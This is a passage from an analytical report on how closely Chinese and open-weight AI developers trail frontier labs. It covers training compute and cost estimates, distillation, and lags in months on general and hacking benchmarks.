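| Moonshot | 4.2 (Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025) | 5.2 |
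| Meta, with its Muse models | 6.0 (Muse Spark, April 2026) | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | 7.7 (GLM-5.1, April 2026) | 10.5 |
| MiniMax | 9.4 (MiniMax-M2.5, February 2026) | 14.7 |

All five were further from the record in September 2026 than at their closest. This is partly because a developer is closest to the record on the day it releases a model. But Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took about seven times as much compute as GPT-5, and xAI hadn't taken the record by September 2026. Compute on that scale seems to be enough to get a company near the frontier, but not to guarantee a lead.

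Meta has fallen out of the group of frontier developers and come back. Its Llama 3.1 was one point below the record in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was almost twelve points below it the following April. Muse Spark halved that gap a year later. A list of frontier developers from mid-2025 could reasonably have left Meta out, but would have needed revising within a year.

Some entrants came from outside the AI industry. Xiaomi, which makes phones and many other products, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that within 12 months the models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter. Gul adds that Meituan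 trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

Usage on OpenRouter is weak evidence of capability, because low prices also attract users and, as Epoch notes, most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter. But Xiaomi and Meituan show that a large company with no history in AI can produce a model many people choose to use.

### A concentrated American field and a crowded Chinese one

Gul sees the frontier in the United States as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia behind them, whereas in China, he writes, dozens of companies produce competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, and many others are large technology companies for which AI models are a sideline.

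The ECI data only partly agree. Of the ten developers within a year's progress of the record in September 2026, six were American and four Chinese, so on this measure China doesn't have more companies near the frontier than the US. Epoch's coverage has gaps, so it could have missed several such companies, though probably not dozens.

The data do support Gul's description of a rotating cast. From January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, to September 2026, the developer with the highest Chinese score changed ten times, among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The company with the highest American score changed five times, and that score was also the highest in the world throughout. In September 2026 the top three Chinese developers were within about two points of one another, while Google, third among the Americans, was more than five points behind Anthropic.

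Chinese companies also released five strong models in eight weeks that summer, by Business Standard's count, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The Alibaba model scores six points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, so the newspaper was probably too generous in reporting that it appeared to match or exceed Fable 5. The analyst Poe Zhao made a more defensible point to the newspaper, that China's progress "no longer looks like a single-company breakthrough".

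The ranking changes again if a different capability is measured. ByteDance, which is absent from the ECI table, leads in video generation with its Seedance model, according to Business Standard, while OpenAI has shelved its own video tool, Sora, because of the cost. Anyone worried about convincing fake video would put ByteDance near the top of the list, even though a frontier defined by general-purpose benchmarks leaves it out.

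It isn't clear how long so many Chinese developers can keep going. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Rob Lea told Business Standard that they are caught in a price war and are putting market share ahead of profit. He cited ByteDance discounts of 99% on prevailing rates. If the fixed costs of training reduce the number of developers, those with other profitable businesses, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are the most likely to survive.

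## What near-frontier training costs and how trailing developers spend less

Whether so many Chinese developers can survive a price war depends partly on what it costs them to train a competitive model. The best-known figure is $5.6 million, for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. If a near-frontier model really cost that little, thousands of companies could afford to train one, and the claim that the frontier requires large compute would be hard to defend.

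### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the long first stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
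| Post-training, the shorter rounds that follow | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048, so pre-training took about 54 days.

DeepSeek acknowledged that this sum covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also omits salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, more than any other expense. Because the sum is based on a rental price, it also doesn't show the size of the initial investment. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, DeepSeek's cluster would cost about $61 million to buy.

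V3's own training run seems to have wasted little, since DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier version of the model. The excluded experiments would include any failures on the way to the final design, as well as the work on an early R1-series model that supplied some of V3's post-training data.

Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the whole budgets of American companies. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi likens this to comparing one firm's spending on apples with another's on food. GPT-4's training run is a better comparison, but the usual figures for the two runs assume different prices per chip-hour. Sastry and colleagues' $100 million for GPT-4 assumes $5.60, while DeepSeek's figure assumes $2. At $5.60, V3 would have cost $15.6 million, and at $2, GPT-4 would have cost about $36 million. At either price, GPT-4's run cost about six times as much as V3's, rather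 than the eighteen times that the headline figures suggest.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in Nature that it had spent $294,000 training R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. That covers only turning V3 into a model that reasons at length, so a developer starting from scratch would also have to count the cost of training V3. The total is about $5.9 million, which leaves out the same expenses as the V3 figure.

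### From dollars to operations

Dollar figures depend on what somebody assumes about rent, so compute is a better measure for testing the third claim. DeepSeek published enough to calculate it. In training, each parameter the model uses takes part in about six operations per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

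The formula counts only active parameters, which matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It consists largely of many small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

The total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is consistent with the reported 2.664 million chip-hours. Together they imply about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, slightly more than the 300 trillion that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100. Anyone can check the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the weights. Only DeepSeek's own report supports the token count, but a much larger run would have needed more chip-hours or implausibly fast chips.

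*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result, starting instead from the rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model of V3's total size, that gives 13.4 trillion tokens. The paper then predicts that training would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3's design follows known scaling laws, so there is no need to suppose a secret breakthrough.

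DeepSeek saved compute mainly through careful engineering. Besides using few parameters per token, it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It also arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while they were calculating. This was especially useful on H800s, because the connections between them are slow relative to their computing speed.

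Other trailing developers have used similar amounts of training compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which brings the total to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch's estimate. The South Korean company SK Telecom used even less. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for a model it describes as competitive with leading open-weight models.

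The table compares these with estimates for three leading American models. Epoch AI's figures for R1 and o1 come from its essay on developers with less compute, and its other figures come from its model table.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Epoch estimate |
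| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Epoch estimate |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 1.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Epoch estimate, speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch estimate, speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch estimate, speculative |

On these figures, R1 took a tenth of o1's compute, and Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's. But every closed-model estimate in the table is speculative. If the GPT-5 estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, the average error when Epoch tested its benchmark-based method, GPT-5 could have taken as little as 5 times or as much as 25 times the compute of Kimi K2.5.

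The evidence therefore goes against a strong version of the third claim, that nobody can get near the frontier without compute comparable to the leaders', but a weaker version holds up well. All five of the cheaper models took more than 10^24 FLOP, at least five times as much as GPT-3, and none came from an individual or a small laboratory.

### The largest runs get dearer while any given ability gets cheaper

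Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the most compute-intensive models since 2016. They included chips, other hardware, energy and staff, but counted only the share of the hardware's value that each model's development used up. As a check, they priced the runs at cloud rental rates. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Energy made up only 2–6% of the total. They wrote that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

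Grok 4 may have reached that level two years early. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, its training run would have needed about 470 million chip-hours at the speed Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100. That would have cost $0.9 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or $2.6 billion at $5.60. On the same assumptions, GPT-5, which scored higher on ECI, would have cost $120 million to $350 million.

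The compute needed to match an existing model keeps falling, but estimates of the rate range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. The next table illustrates how much the difference matters. It starts with a $100 million run in 2023 and assumes that the cost of the largest run rises 2.4-fold a year while the price of compute stays the same. It then shows what matching the 2023 model would cost at each rate.

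| Year | Largest run | Matching the 2023 model, threefold a year | Matching the 2023 model, sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | $240 million | $33 million | $1.7 million |
| 2025 | $580 million | $11 million | $28,000 |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $3.7 million | $460 |

Nobody trains a model like GPT-4 from scratch for $460, the bottom right-hand figure, so sixtyfold a year cannot have been the rate for that level of ability over three years. DeepSeek-V3 gives a more realistic rate. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used a sixth of the compute, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. This is a minimum, because V3 was a better model than GPT-4. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

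### Why the efficiency estimates disagree so much

The low estimates mostly hold fixed a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues used 2.8-fold a year in their model. The high estimates are based on the cheapest later model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Scores can improve much faster than loss because a developer can train for the kind of problem in the test. Scores also reflect the effects of post-training, which mostly don't show up in loss on ordinary text. In a small example from *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training and has the same number of parameters.

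The estimated rate of savings also depends on which models are compared, and it is highest when a pioneer is compared over a short period with the follower that used the least compute. A company that does something first doesn't know which parts of its recipe are necessary, and it has little reason to find the cheapest version before launching. Followers know that the thing is possible and roughly how it works. R1 appeared four months after o1 with about a tenth of its estimated compute. At that rate, compute would fall a thousandfold in a year, but this was one new method spreading quickly, and nobody could repeat it every four months.

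Part of the apparent saving is also a transfer of costs. A reasoning model does some of its work while answering, and the compute this uses doesn't count as training. If a developer trains on a stronger model's outputs, the total also leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. A measure that ignores both will count these transfers as progress.

The low estimates are closer to how fast a developer working alone could cut its costs, while the high ones are closer to how fast a developer could match a particular result by learning from the leader's example and perhaps its outputs. At threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute needs about two years to match an existing model, compared with less than seven months at sixtyfold.

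### Inventing and copying with a tenth of the compute

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the difference. It considered inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A method helps followers catch up only if it helps them more than the leaders. If both become three times as efficient, the tenfold gap remains.

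The first route has some merit, because scarcity forces a developer to look for savings. DeepSeek has produced two widely admired ones, a way of compressing what a model has to store about a long text and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A large company may be more cautious, because a risky idea that fails in a very large training run wastes a lot of money. But testing an idea also takes compute, and some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale.

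The leaders can also pay more for talent. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for living costs. Epoch thinks invention is more likely to favour the companies with the most compute, because Google and OpenAI developed today's transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

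Developers have had more success with replication. DeepMind gave only a high-level description of AlphaFold 2 when it announced the model, but within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

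However, a developer that copies a method still has to use it in a new training run. If the run takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance. Epoch also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they could look up what works. And the leaders read what their followers publish. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, traces the memory compression in Moonshot's K3 and the way the model distributes work among experts back to DeepSeek's published designs, which Anthropic can use as well.

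### Training on a stronger model's answers

Epoch considers distillation the most promising of the three routes. The word originally meant only training a "student" model on the probabilities a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, but a student model can still learn a good deal from it.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into four smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch reports the models' scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

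| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation saves depends heavily on the subject. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 95% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. Epoch calculated that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. But the students were built on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already paid to pre-train, and learned from a teacher that DeepSeek had paid for.

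The evidence is thinner for a broad set of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch guesses from this evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

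A recent open model has a similar pattern of strengths, whatever methods its developers used. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model, which has 23 billion active parameters, beats the closed GPT-5.6 Terra on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, but that expert-level science remains its main weakness. Developers can apparently lower the cost of some abilities long before others.

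Distillation has other limits. A much smaller model can't retain all of its teacher's knowledge, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same range of abilities. A distilled model's benchmark scores may also overstate how well it works in practice. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so trailing developers still have to build a system for that and pay to run it. Leading developers can also keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers.

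Epoch concluded that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and that the other two routes add little because they help leaders and trailing developers alike. It acknowledged that the evidence is patchy and did not rule out a surprise on the scale of reasoning models. But it also expects leaders to increasingly use their own models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

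This estimate fits the observed lag fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. If distillation and other copying reduce a tenfold gap to between twofold and threefold, and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the lag formula gives four to six months. The full tenfold gap would give just over a year. The agreement proves little because the inputs are so uncertain, but it makes copying a plausible explanation for most of the difference between that longer lag and the observed one.

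### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax allegedly had the most exchanges with the model, at least 10 million. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, and estimates a total of 100 billion tokens.

One hundred billion tokens is less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion used to pre-train Kimi K2, so it could not replace pre-training. But it is a lot for post-training, since DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens, in 800,000 examples, to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price Fortune (2026) gives for output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 100 billion tokens would cost only $5 million.

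Outsiders can't easily verify the allegation, because the counts come from a company with a commercial interest and only the companies involved have the records. Some researchers have looked for indirect signs by checking which models use the same words unusually often. On this evidence, DeepSeek may have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give the method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Shared word habits don't prove deliberate distillation, since the web is now full of AI-written text.

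Borrowing also goes from China to the United States, sometimes openly. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released in July 2026. Because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, the American start-up could do this on its own computers without an account at Moonshot. Whether the copying is permitted makes little difference to the third claim, because the borrowing developer still gets part of the benefit of a training run that someone else paid for.

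### Kimi K3 was a larger model as well as a more efficient one

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a useful test of these arguments because it came close to the leading closed models and Moonshot explained where the improvement came from. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI claimed about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, the figure comes from comparing the two designs' scaling curves, so it describes how much less pre-training compute K3 needs for the same result. Moonshot had every reason to advertise its progress, yet a 2.5-fold gain in a year is close to the low end of the efficiency estimates.

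Some of the gain comes from the architecture. A standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples this work. Three-quarters of K3's layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work grows only in proportion to the length. Each layer can also draw selectively on the results of much earlier layers, which otherwise fade as data pass through the network. K3 has 896 experts, or specialized subnetworks, and sends each token through 16 of them. Moonshot attributes the rest of the gain to better data and training methods.

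K3 is also larger than K2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, compared with just under 33 billion in K2. Even on the same number of tokens, K3 would have taken 3.2 times as much compute to train, so size contributed at least as much as efficiency did.

Moonshot, which had the strongest open-weight model, seems to have agreed with the third claim. According to genaiassembling, its technical report argues that open developers had concentrated on post-training while their models stayed at about a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless they also scaled up pre-training.

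The launch announcement gives neither K3's training compute nor its number of training tokens, so any estimate has to assume a token count. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, like K2, the formula gives about 1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it was trained on about 30 trillion, like K2.5, the formula gives 1.9 × 10^25, about the same as GPT-4. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, the final run would have cost $16 million to $32 million. If K3 is in that range, it used between a seventh and a third of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, a model from almost a year earlier.

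Distillation probably helped as well. Thezvi thinks that Claude's outputs, most likely those of Fable 5, clearly contributed to K3 but explain nowhere near all of its performance, though this is an informed guess. He also thinks K3 performs about as one would expect from a Kimi model of its size. He adds that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score puts K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which would be surprising if Moonshot had found a dramatic new shortcut. Moonshot did much of K3's distillation in-house, training nine specialised teacher models and combining what they had learned into one.

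K3's price also suggests that it isn't a cheap imitation. Fortune lists it at $15 per million output tokens, against $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise contrasts K3's price with that of R1, which was much cheaper than its American rivals. Price is weak evidence about training, since it mainly reflects the cost of running a model and what customers will pay. But Moonshot is well funded, having raised $2 billion in May 2026.

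Moonshot may also have used an unusually large share of its compute for training. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that AI use took off later in China, so developers there have fewer customers to serve, although they also have far less compute overall. Researchers at Moonshot were shocked to hear that a colleague at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-class machines. The advantage of having few customers disappears as a developer gains more of them, and after K3's launch Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of compute.

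## How far followers lag on benchmarks

How close Kimi K3 came to the leading closed models depends on who tested it. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced the model on 16 July 2026. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A week later, British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking.

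Whether followers arrive late enough to leave time to act depends on how many months they lag. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. Since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same lag.

### Two lags for one model

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they define it differently. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and posted its weights on 4 November. A month later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached the level of a closed American model on the Progress Index within 93 days. Most readers would take this to mean that Moonshot needed 93 days to catch up.

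The 93 days seem instead to run from 1 September to 3 December, the day before the article appeared. The article's other figure, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo to match Claude Fable 5, also ends on 3 December when counted from Fable 5's release on 9 June. Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after 1 September, so the model was 64 days behind when people could first download it. The other 29 days passed after the weights were posted.

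The lag at release stays fixed, while the current lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Suppose each record-setting open model is L months behind at release and the next one comes T months later. The current lag then climbs from L to L + T before it drops again, so

average current lag = L + T/2

If the lag at release (L) is 64 days and a new record is set every four months, the average lag is about 125 days, or roughly twice L. Both definitions are valid, but comparing studies that use different ones is close to meaningless.

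### Lags on broad sets of benchmarks

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the record-holder wasn't significantly better. To judge significance, it resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. The open model counts as level with an older record-holder if it wins in at least 5% of these resamples.

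That rule favors the followers. A model that scores lower in 94% of the resamples still counts as having caught up, and noisier scores shorten the measured lag. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and its score of 151.6 was the highest of any open model in Epoch's May table. Closed models had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release and more than six months behind by the end of Epoch's period.

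The 8-point gap also supports the longer figure. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the leaders need about seven months to gain that much. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which scores about 8 points higher. Six or seven months is therefore a better reading of Epoch's 2026 data than four for judging when followers have probably caught up, rather than when they might have.

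Other collections of benchmarks give shorter lags. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 points in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 at 60 on the Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses this index to measure lags at release. For each of the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model, it counts the months since the release of the first closed model with the same score. DeepSeek-V3 had the longest lag, at 9.8 months in December 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest, at 2.2 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

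A separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, based mostly on Epoch's data, shows nearly the opposite trend. It takes a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each score. This gives about 110 lags at release. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. It has grown since then.

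The longest lag on one measure and the shortest on the other come from two DeepSeek models released less than a month apart, V3 and R1, of which only R1 was a reasoning model. A trend that starts from V3 will tend to show followers catching up, and one that starts from R1 will tend to show them falling behind, so neither is a good starting point for a forecast.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and uses new benchmarks for each. For each era, it measures how long open models took to match a leading closed model from the start of that era.

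- In the era of early scaling, Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024.
- In the reasoning era, the May 2025 version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months.
- In the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era and call the trend remarkably consistent. But the drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is a little less than half, and the drop to six months is less than a third. Three eras, with boundaries chosen afterwards, are weak evidence of a trend. The approach does avoid the problem that old benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models once all of them score near 100%.

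### Results on tests the developers didn't choose

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is the clearest case of a developer's results differing from an outside tester's. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five subjects and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

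The difference comes from a few of the tests. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen the version CAISI used. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other four benchmarks in the table are public.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
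| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined its results with a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is

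p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

The eight-month lag depends on CAISI's weighting, which counts the five subjects equally. In mathematics alone, V4 Pro hardly lags at all, partly because the leaders have little room left to improve on the tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them, but someone with different priorities could reasonably find a shorter lag.

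The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model on par in overall ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues also matched it with GPT-5.2, using entirely different benchmarks. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

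### Lags in hacking ability

Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the best data on lag, largely because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on it since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

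AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a long attack alone on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

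Kimi K3 came out too late for that comparison. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model builds the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for each milestone it reaches. The top milestone is running any code the attacker likes on the target.

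"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table includes the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the top milestone | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
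| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The two institutes reported gaps in ability but not a lag in months. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows a rough guess at the lag. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench in that report. If the two reports' scores are comparable, K3 was still below that level in July. The comparison is uncertain because GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the reports.

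K3 looks much closer when judged by whether it can complete the task at all. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. According to AISI, GPT-5.5, which came out less than three months before K3, did so in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that K3 succeeds less often than GPT-5.5. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, gives a longer estimate in October 2026, putting Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a hacking version of the ECI. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a visual test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. This is close to the lag that Epoch's stricter rule produced on general benchmarks.

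### Why the results disagree

Two models have enough results for a direct comparison of the tests. In the table, brackets show the closed model that the open model matched.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | 2 months (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | up to 2 months, coding only (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Intelligence Index | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
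| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI, hacking | no estimate | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | no estimate | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| AISI, simulated networks | over 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | almost 7 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |

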